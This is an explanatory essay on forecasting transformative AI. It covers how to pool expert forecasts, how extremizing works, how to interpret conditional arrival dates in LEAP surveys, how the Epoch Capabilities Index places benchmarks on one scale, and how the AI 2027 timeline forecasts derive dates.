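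|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 16% | 2038 | 75% | 11 years |
| Averaged quantiles | 3% | 2041 | 93% | 6 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 13% | 2036 | over 99% | 5 years |

The variance of the linear pool is the average of the two forecasts' variances plus the variance of their centres around the midpoint, which measures their disagreement. Here that is (16 + 64)/2 + 81 = 121, so the standard deviation is 11. Averaging the quantiles leaves out the disagreement, so the result is only as wide as a typical individual forecast. The logarithmic pool is narrower still and lies closer to A, because A is more confident.

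The two combined distributions also differ in shape. The linear pool has two peaks, near 2032 and 2050, with a trough around 2041. Averaging the quantiles gives a single peak in 2041, a year that neither forecaster considers especially likely.

Whether this is a defect depends on why A and B disagree. If they are applying the same method to the same data and each makes small mistakes, the correct date probably lies between theirs, and averaging the dates is sensible. But if A thinks AI will soon automate its own research and B thinks bottlenecks in the physical economy will slow it down, a date in the middle might be the least likely outcome. Disagreements about transformative AI are mostly of this second kind, concerning how benchmark results translate into economic effects more than how to interpret any one benchmark. This favours the linear pool, which Grace and colleagues used when they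 averaged their respondents' fitted curves.

The disagreement term is large in practice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on LEAP's first surveys, reports that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecast each account for roughly half of the total variation. If variation here means variance, averaging quantiles would give a distribution at most about 70% as wide as the linear pool. A reader who took it for the panel's full uncertainty would underestimate the probability the panel gives to both very early and very late dates.

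### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

The linear pool has a flaw of its own, which an example from Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, helps to explain. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and each of two forecasters sees a flip of it before giving a probability that it has two heads. After heads the right answer is 2/3. After tails it is 0, since a two-headed coin cannot land tails. If the two forecasters see different flips, the possibilities are:

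| Flips | How often | Average forecast | How often the coin is two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 62.5% | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the average of their forecasts is not. When both see heads, each has a piece of evidence that the other lacks, but the average reflects only one piece. When only one sees tails, that settles the question, but the average still gives half the weight to the other forecaster, who doesn't know the answer.

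The problem is general. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that combining well-calibrated distributions linearly can only make calibration worse. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probabilities for an event is uncalibrated and underconfident. Krüger's paper gives the size of the error. Taken at face value, the average forecasts in the table imply an expected Brier score of 0.194, but the actual expected score is 0.139. The gap of 0.056 is exactly twice the average disagreement between the forecasters. Disagreement counts twice because it makes the pool both less confident and more accurate. The pool still does better than either forecaster alone (0.167), but worse than someone who saw both flips could do (0.100).

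Krüger shows that, under mild conditions, averaging quantiles produces less underconfidence than the linear pool but still does not turn calibrated distributions into a calibrated one.

All these results assume calibrated forecasters, but real experts often give ranges that are too narrow. Using data from a large risk study, Hora found that an equally weighted average of overconfident experts' forecasts can be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, most of the improvement came with the first five or six experts. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, similarly attribute the linear pool's long record of success to its tendency to widen distributions, since the ones people pool are usually too narrow.

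With enough past cases, an analyst can correct the pool itself. The *beta-transformed* linear pool passes each probability on the averaged curve through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. If both are 1, nothing changes. If both are 2, a pooled probability x becomes 3x² − 2x³, so the linear pool of A and B would fall from 16% to 7% by 2030 and rise from 75% to 84% by 2050. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this method to waiting times, which have the same mathematical form as arrival dates. But it estimates the parameters from past weather events, of which there are thousands, and there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to estimate them from.

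Ideally, an analyst would pool the forecasters' information instead of their forecasts. As Gneiting and Ranjan note, this is seldom feasible, partly because experts cannot always say what their intuitions rest on. Written rationales help a little. If two experts cite the same trend, the analyst can count it as one piece of evidence instead of two.

### Extremizing

*Extremizing* means moving a pooled probability towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. A simple way to do this is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, 67% (odds of 2) becomes 80% (odds of 4), and 33% becomes 20%.

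In the coin example, 80% is the right answer if the forecasters each saw heads on a different flip. If they saw the same flip, the right answer is still 67%, and extremizing would be a mistake. The forecasts are identical in either case, so the analyst cannot tell whether to extremize without knowing whether the forecasters have different information.

Satopää and colleagues turn this into a formula. In their model, each of N forecasters holds a share δ of all the information that will decide the event, and any two of them have a proportion λ of their information in common. The analyst converts the probabilities to *probits*, the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve (0.52 for 70%), averages them and multiplies the average by

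γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − δγ), where γ = N / ((N − 1)λ + 1).

If ten forecasters each hold a tenth of the information and their averaged forecast is 70%, the corrected forecast depends heavily on the overlap:

| Overlap between any two forecasters | Multiplier | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 70% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 84% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 99% |

The evidence that extremizing works comes largely from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. It had 100 to 150 questions a year about world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by April 2013. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, won clearly, and several studies of its data found that extremizing improved its averaged forecasts. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää,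 Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives a version of extremizing with a single adjustable parameter and uses forecasts from over 1,300 experts.

The 2016 paper by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar compared four pooling methods on 123 questions from the tournament's second year, using forecasts from 44 superforecasters. The simple mean had the worst Brier score, and the information-overlap model, which estimates δ and λ from the forecasts themselves, had the best. However, only 23 of the 123 events happened, and the comparison was meant more as a demonstration than as a thorough test.

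In the same data, forecasts from teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing, which fits the model because the teams were well informed and shared what they knew. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also seemed to need less.

AI forecasters are more like the teams than like scattered volunteers. They read the same benchmark results and trend charts, and often one another's reports, so the case for extremizing their average is weak.

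Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction when the event starts out unlikely. The model above assumes that, without any evidence, the chance would be 50%. Suppose it is 10% instead, and two forecasters with independent evidence both arrive at 20%. Each forecaster's evidence raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Applying both factors gives odds of 0.5625, or a probability of 36%, but extremizing away from 50% would push the forecast below 20%. The forecast should instead move away from the starting probability, and people disagree about what that is for transformative AI.

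If 21% is the pooled probability of transformative AI by some date, extremizing with a = 2 would reduce it to 6% without any new evidence. The AI Digest survey's three questions on OpenAI's risk ratings are a small example of this danger. All three events happened. Extremizing the median forecasts with a = 2 would have improved the two that were above 50% but cut the third from 30% to 16%, worsening the overall Brier score from 0.26 to 0.29.

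### Two requirements that conflict

Statisticians have also compared pooling rules by the kinds of consistency they preserve. Gneiting and Ranjan mention two such properties from the older literature, and the linear and logarithmic pools each have only one of them.

One requirement, agreement with marginal probabilities, is that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event. The linear pool satisfies this. For forecasters A and B above, it gives 16% by 2030 whether an analyst pools their whole curves or only their probabilities for the yes-or-no question "will it arrive by 2030?" The logarithmic pool gives 13% from the whole curves but 5% from the yes-or-no question, so an analyst could change the result by rewording the question.

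Medians also fail when people split their probability across several scenarios, because the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the second 20%, 70% and 10%, and the third 10%, 20% and 70%. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports medians for single events but means for distributions, so that each distribution sums to 100%.

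The Forecasting Research Institute also gives means for a LEAP question on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to the level of agriculture and an 11% chance to the level above it, the rise of humans. Because these are means, they can be added to give an average probability of 35% for an impact at least as great as agriculture's.

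The other requirement applies when everyone learns the same new fact and agrees on how strongly it supports the event. The result should be the same whether the forecasters update first and the analyst then pools their forecasts, or the analyst pools first and then updates. Suppose two forecasters give the event probabilities of 20% and 80%, and then see a test result that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not. Updating multiplies each forecaster's odds by 4, which raises their probabilities to 50% and 94%.

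| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 80% | 72% |
| Logarithmic pool | 80% | 80% |

The linear pool falls short because its weights stay equal after the test result. The forecaster at 80% had more reason to expect that result, and so should get more weight. Suppose the result had an 80% chance if the event was coming and a 20% chance if not. Then the forecaster at 80% gave the result a 68% chance, and the other gave it a 32% chance. If the analyst uses these as the new weights, the linear pool also comes to 80%.

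When there are three or more possible outcomes, a pool of either kind can satisfy both requirements only if it gives one forecaster all the weight. For dates of transformative AI, the linear pool is usually the better choice. Decisions depend on the probability of arrival by a particular year, and the linear pool gives the same probability however the question divides up the other years. An analyst can correct its failure under updating by changing the weights, as above. Its wider distribution is also useful when forecasters may all be too confident. The geometric mean of odds is more attractive for a single yes-or-no question when the analyst has reason to trust the group's very low probabilities.

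### Events that may never happen

An arrival curve need not reach 100%. If q is the probability that the event happens at all before some final date, and G(t) is the curve for its timing given that it does, then

F(t) = q × G(t).

LEAP's question about AGI has this form. The 2050 date that the Forecasting Research Institute reported from its survey of April and May 2026 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave 80%. The conditional quartiles on either side of it are 2039 and 2065. Multiplying through gives:

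| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. The Institute's headline gives the median forecast as 2050 without stating the condition, so a reader who took it literally would place the median about seven years too early. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional probability of arrival by 2047 is about 40%. The 20% left out of the condition covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all.

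If q is below 50%, the forecast has no median date. Averaging quantiles then fails because there is no year to average. The linear pool still works, because someone who thinks the event will never happen has a curve that stays at zero.

The multiplication is only approximate because the published figures are medians of separate answers. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 100%, 80% and 50% for AGI before 2100, and probabilities of 30%, 90% and 50% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 30%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 30%.

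Means have a similar problem. Suppose one expert is certain that AGI will arrive and gives an 80% chance of it arriving by 2040. Another gives a 40% chance of it ever arriving and, if it does, a 10% chance of it arriving by 2040. Their overall probabilities of AGI by 2040 are 80% and 4%, which average 42%. Averaging their answers to each question first, then multiplying the averages, gives 70% × 45%, or about 32%. If experts who are surer of AGI also expect it sooner, pooling the answers separately understates the probability of early arrival. Multiplying each expert's two probabilities before pooling avoids this, but requires the individual responses.

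The published quartiles also appear to be medians of individual experts' quartiles. If so, they leave out most of the disagreement between experts, just as averaged quantiles do, and a linear pool of the same answers would be wider. This may partly explain why the chance of about 20% for AGI by 2039 looks low beside the 35% that the average expert gave to AI having an impact on the scale of agriculture by 2040. The events also differ, since AI could have such an impact without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI.

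As worded, the question is about whether the panel agrees that AGI exists, so the answer can differ from the probability of AGI itself. An expert might give AGI an 85% chance of arriving before 2100, expect the panel to recognise it 92% of the time, and allow a 10% chance that the panel would wrongly declare it if AGI did not exist. That expert should answer 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 80%. The panel could also take years to recognise AGI, which would make the expert's dates for the panel's agreement later than their dates for AGI.

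A related wording led to a mistake in the LEAP white paper by Murphy and colleagues. LEAP had asked experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of slow, moderate and rapid progress as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the paper originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

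The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 23%. Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The Institute asked about the panel because a future vote gives it something to score the forecasts against. But readers cannot tell from the answers how likely each expert thought rapid progress was, and some respondents may have misread the question and given a probability anyway. The 23% therefore cannot be pooled with probabilities under any of the rules.

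## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Averaging and pooling give an analyst one forecast for each benchmark. These forecasts are percentages on different tests, so their average has no clear meaning. On the four AI Digest benchmarks with percentage scores, the best scores at the end of 2025 averaged 69%. Leaving out FrontierMath would raise the average to 78.5% with no change in what AI can do.

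According to Epoch AI, benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. An average over a fixed set of tests then flattens even if AI keeps improving, and adding harder tests lowers it. Two models' averages also often cover different tests, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems by estimating every benchmark's difficulty and every model's capability together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on this method. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

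### From scores to capability

The method assumes that model m's score on benchmark b, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is the benchmark's slope and σ is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a much weaker model scores near 0% and a much stronger one scores near 100%.

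A benchmark's slope determines how fast its score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gain of ten percentage points on WeirdML therefore indicates much more progress than the same gain on ARC-AGI.

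The equation comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. Exam designers apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores on whole benchmarks because question-level results are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding information, much as near-duplicate forecasts distort an average.

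### An example with two benchmarks and three models

Suppose evaluators have run three models on an easy test and a hard one, but never ran model C on the easy test:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 42.5% |
| B | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| C | not run | 62% | 62% |

Rearranging the equation gives α(C − D) = ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score. The right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds.

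1. Set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A's log odds on it are 1 and B's are 2, so those are their capabilities.
2. On the hard test, A's log odds are −2 and B's are 0. A gain of 1 in capability raises the log odds by 2, so the slope is 2. B scores 50%, so the difficulty equals B's capability, which is 2.
3. C's log odds on the hard test are 0.49. Dividing by the slope puts C about 0.24 above the test's difficulty, at 2.24.

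C is therefore slightly more capable than B, even though C's average score is lower. The equation also predicts that C would score about 90% on the easy test.

This works because A and B took both tests. If A had skipped the hard test, B's 50% would still put that test's difficulty at 2, but any slope would fit, so C's ability could be anywhere above 2. If no model had taken both tests, we couldn't put them on the same scale.

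The example also shows why saturated tests provide little information. On the easy test, an increase from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, while an increase from 97% to 98% corresponds to 0.42. A few questions with wrong answer keys could therefore change a top model's capability estimate substantially.

### Fixing and fitting the scale

Setting the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 was arbitrary, but some such choice is necessary because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, only differences between ECI values are meaningful.

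With real data, no set of values fits every score exactly. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used these scores to estimate 253 values. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The fit uses no release dates or data on computing power, so it doesn't assume a trend over time.

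Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes that scores near 0% and 100% are less noisy than scores in the middle. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The two anchor models have fixed values, so every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

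Because all the values are fitted together, new results can change old ones. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, by 153.3 to 153.1. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about the index should specify which version will settle it.

### The trend and the forecasts

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had grown by about 0.55 units a year since 2023 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's growth at that rate is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they dropped benchmarks at random, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46), and the new interval barely overlaps the original one. The choice of starting date matters at least as much as the uncertainty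 within the interval.

Extending the main trend for three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. To make this easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The reported forecast is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives 17 weeks only if a week is counted as 168 hours, so the forecast would be about 70 working weeks of 40 hours. The conversion also magnifies errors, because a difference of 0.1 in capability changes the time horizon by about 45%.

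The trend has held so far. On the ECI scale, 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. It was still the highest-scoring model in the data Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, which predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A gap of under three months between records is not unusual.

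Epoch AI now estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Among non-reasoning models the rate was 6 points a year. The current trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027. The 90% interval for a record-setting model released then is 166 to 176, a range equal to almost nine months of progress. The AI Futures Project uses the index as the capability scale in its timeline model.

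The interval reflects uncertainty in the scores and the scatter of models around the line, but not the possibility that the line bends. Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 would have given about 144, nearly 19 points below Claude Fable 5's score.

### Detecting an acceleration

Forecasters will want to know quickly if AI begins to speed up its own development. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect this by simulating scores for models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled. They fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities of the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope increased enough after the bend. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, they detected the acceleration within two to three months.

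However, the alarm also went off in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If a doubling has a 10% chance of occurring in some period, only about 23% of the method's alarms would be correct, even if it never missed a doubling (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38)). Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

On the real scores, the method detected a bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the preset threshold of 2.

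Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the same idea differently, by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicts later data, mainly over the following six months. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with progress roughly two to three times faster among reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well. These curves give similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones for 2035, so this evidence cannot determine the long-run shape of the trend.

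An index built from WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are easier to train on because a computer can check the answers. The WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the index could also have missed a real acceleration. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all abilities sped up together.

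### Index first, or forecast first

An analyst with scores on thirty benchmarks can build an index and forecast that, or forecast each benchmark and combine the results afterwards.

Building the index first gives a much longer record. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, and o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, so neither test alone can show a long trend. An index also averages out some of the quirks of single tests. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%, and two did worse than guessing the average. This favours the index, but the index and the time horizon both rise over time, and two rising series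 will correlate even if they have little else in common.

An analyst can convert a forecast of the index back into a forecast of a benchmark score, but should put the whole distribution through the curve, not just its centre. Suppose the index is equally likely to be 160 or 180, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2. The score would be 27% at the lower index value and 95% at the higher one, so the expected score is 61%. Using the average index value of 170 gives 73%, which is too high.

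This route loses whatever is specific to one benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the fitted curve predicts too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone forecasting next year's best score on that test would benefit from also looking at its recent trend. Ho and colleagues say in a footnote that the index may help most with benchmarks that have few results, but that extrapolating the benchmark directly may be better where a single capability score fits badly. They also warn that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. That would make forecasts for those benchmarks too low.

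Forecasting each benchmark first keeps these differences and lets the analyst use specialist knowledge, such as news that a developer is training heavily on computer chores. But each forecast then rests on a short record, and the analyst still has to combine them. Suppose that, in the earlier example, forecasters expect next year's best model to score 95% on the easy test and 75% on the hard one, and either forecast could be off by three points:

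| Test | Forecast score | Implied capability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92–98% | 2.4–3.9 |
| Hard | 72–78% | 2.5–2.6 |

The hard test should get nearly all the weight, because its curve is steep where the model is likely to score. A simple average of the two capability estimates would give the easy test far too much influence. The case for weighting forecasters equally doesn't apply here, because these weights come from the known shape of the curves rather than from anyone's track record.

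One strong new model can raise the scores on every benchmark at once, so an analyst who treats thirty benchmark forecasts as independent will be far too confident about the combined result.

Ho and colleagues did not test whether building the index first or forecasting each benchmark separately gives more accurate forecasts. Building the index first seems better for forecasting the general level of AI over several years, because most current benchmarks will saturate in that time. Forecasting separately is better when the target depends on a particular ability or when abilities are progressing at different speeds. Neither approach shows whether a gain in index points brings the target closer.

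### How much one ability explains

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but defend it as the simplest assumption to try first. The fitted equation explains about 86% of the variation in scores. That figure overstates how well one number explains the differences between models, because much of the variation comes from some benchmarks being harder than others.

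Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines those differences more directly. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Half is a large share for a single factor, but other abilities and noise account for the rest. The researchers also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

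Epoch AI compared models' scores on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI cautions that results spanning several years exaggerate such correlations, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything. The correlation may be considerably weaker among models released in the same few months, and that correlation is more relevant to predicting whether today's models will be good at some new task.

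The second component in the analysis was only borderline significant, but models that scored high on it tended to be good at tasks that require many steps with software tools, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Other studies have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found a single general factor.

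The reason for the common factor matters more to a forecaster than its exact size. Epoch AI describes two possible reasons, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of task, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on each ability in turn.

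In the deep world, a forecast of the index also applies to untested tasks, but in the contingent world it applies only to abilities that developers keep paying to improve. A fall in investment could then slow progress on some of those abilities long before others. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The flat WeirdML trend is also weak evidence for it. The truth is probably somewhere between the two worlds.

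### Abilities that lag behind

Suppose an index combines ten equally informative benchmarks. Scores on the nine that test text rise by 14 points a year, while the score on the tenth, which tests vision, does not change. The index will still rise by nearly 13 points a year, even though the target may be no closer if it requires good vision.

No single index can rank people and models correctly on both visual perception and science questions. Most people get nearly full marks on the Visual Physics Comprehension Test but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues found differences among models too. On GeoBench, which tests models with images as well as text, several Claude models scored lower than their general capability predicted, while Gemini models scored higher.

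An index can also hide unreliability. Ho and colleagues used average scores, which do not show whether a model would get the same question right every time. When a model had several results from different test settings, they used the highest. Unreliability matters most in long tasks. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and failures are independent, a 20-step task will succeed only 54% of the time.

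Models with equal index values also may not be equally useful. Ho and colleagues note that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically valuable work, and that their own selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI points out that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

Learning from experience may be another lagging ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI struggled with it in EBR-bench, a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. Most benchmarks give a model no chance to learn from one task to the next, so an index built from them barely measures this ability.

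Deliberate training for particular tests could bias the index in the other direction. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose scores AI companies publicise with those whose scores they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised ones, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A partial remedy is to build several indices. Epoch AI publishes separate ones for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as its main index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse in other areas. An analyst who thinks the target depends on vision or on long projects could build indices for those abilities and forecast each one separately, if enough models have scores on enough of the same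 benchmarks.

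## Getting from component forecasts to a date for the target

A forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index will reach 170 in January 2027 gives no date for transformative AI unless someone specifies the index value the target requires. Nobody knows that value, or whether any value would be enough. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises against using benchmark scores to talk about a "fraction of the way to AGI" and suggests treating most benchmarks as loose rankings.

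Averaging the component forecasts does not give a date for the target. Suppose forecasters expect AI to complete month-long software projects in 2027, to run laboratory experiments unaided in 2029, and to do most office work in 2033. The mean is about 2030. But if any one of these abilities is enough for the target, it arrives in 2027, and if the target requires all three, it cannot arrive before 2033. If it also requires something that nobody has forecast, it could arrive in 2045.

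An analyst has to state how the component forecasts relate to the target, and can do this in three main ways. One is to extend a measured trend to a threshold and add time for whatever the measure omits. Another is to say which components are necessary for the target and which are sufficient. The third is to estimate how likely the target is under each possible outcome of a component.

### Extending a trend to a threshold

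The best-known example is the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman within about two years. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that would let the company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

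Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon. In early 2025 the best public model had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, and they estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of working time. Lifland thought real projects would require about six months, but raised the threshold to ten years on METR's tasks, partly because those tasks are tidier than real work.

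Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a 40–45% chance that the trend would speed up by itself, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. This assumption matters more than the threshold does. Before any allowance for cost, speed or AI's help with research, the waiting times from March 2025 are:

| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
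| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Raising the threshold 80-fold adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and infinitely many take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so every threshold, however high, is reached before the end of 2028.

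Lifland put more weight on the other method, *benchmarks and gaps*. It starts with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, then adds a separate estimate of the extra time needed for each thing the benchmark omits. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours per problem. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6, and an S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

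An AI that saturates RE-Bench could still be far from doing an engineer's job. The problems involve little existing code, for example, and a scoring program tells the AI how well it is doing. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the last, and estimated the gap between each one and the next in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The medians were:

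| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests or scores | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
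| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

These figures are mostly judgment, though partly based on data. To estimate the gap in feedback, Jurkovic looked at how far AI lagged on METR's messier tasks. On messy tasks that took less than an hour, the best success rate matched what models had achieved on tidy ones 15 months before. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. Jurkovic combined this with other rough calculations to get a median of 3 months and an 80% range of 0.5 to 18 months. Lifland's range for the same gap was 0.8 to 45 months.

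The model then converts these months into calendar time. It assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research, until a superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times faster in Jurkovic's. It also assumes that computing power will grow more slowly from 2029. The resulting median dates were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch.

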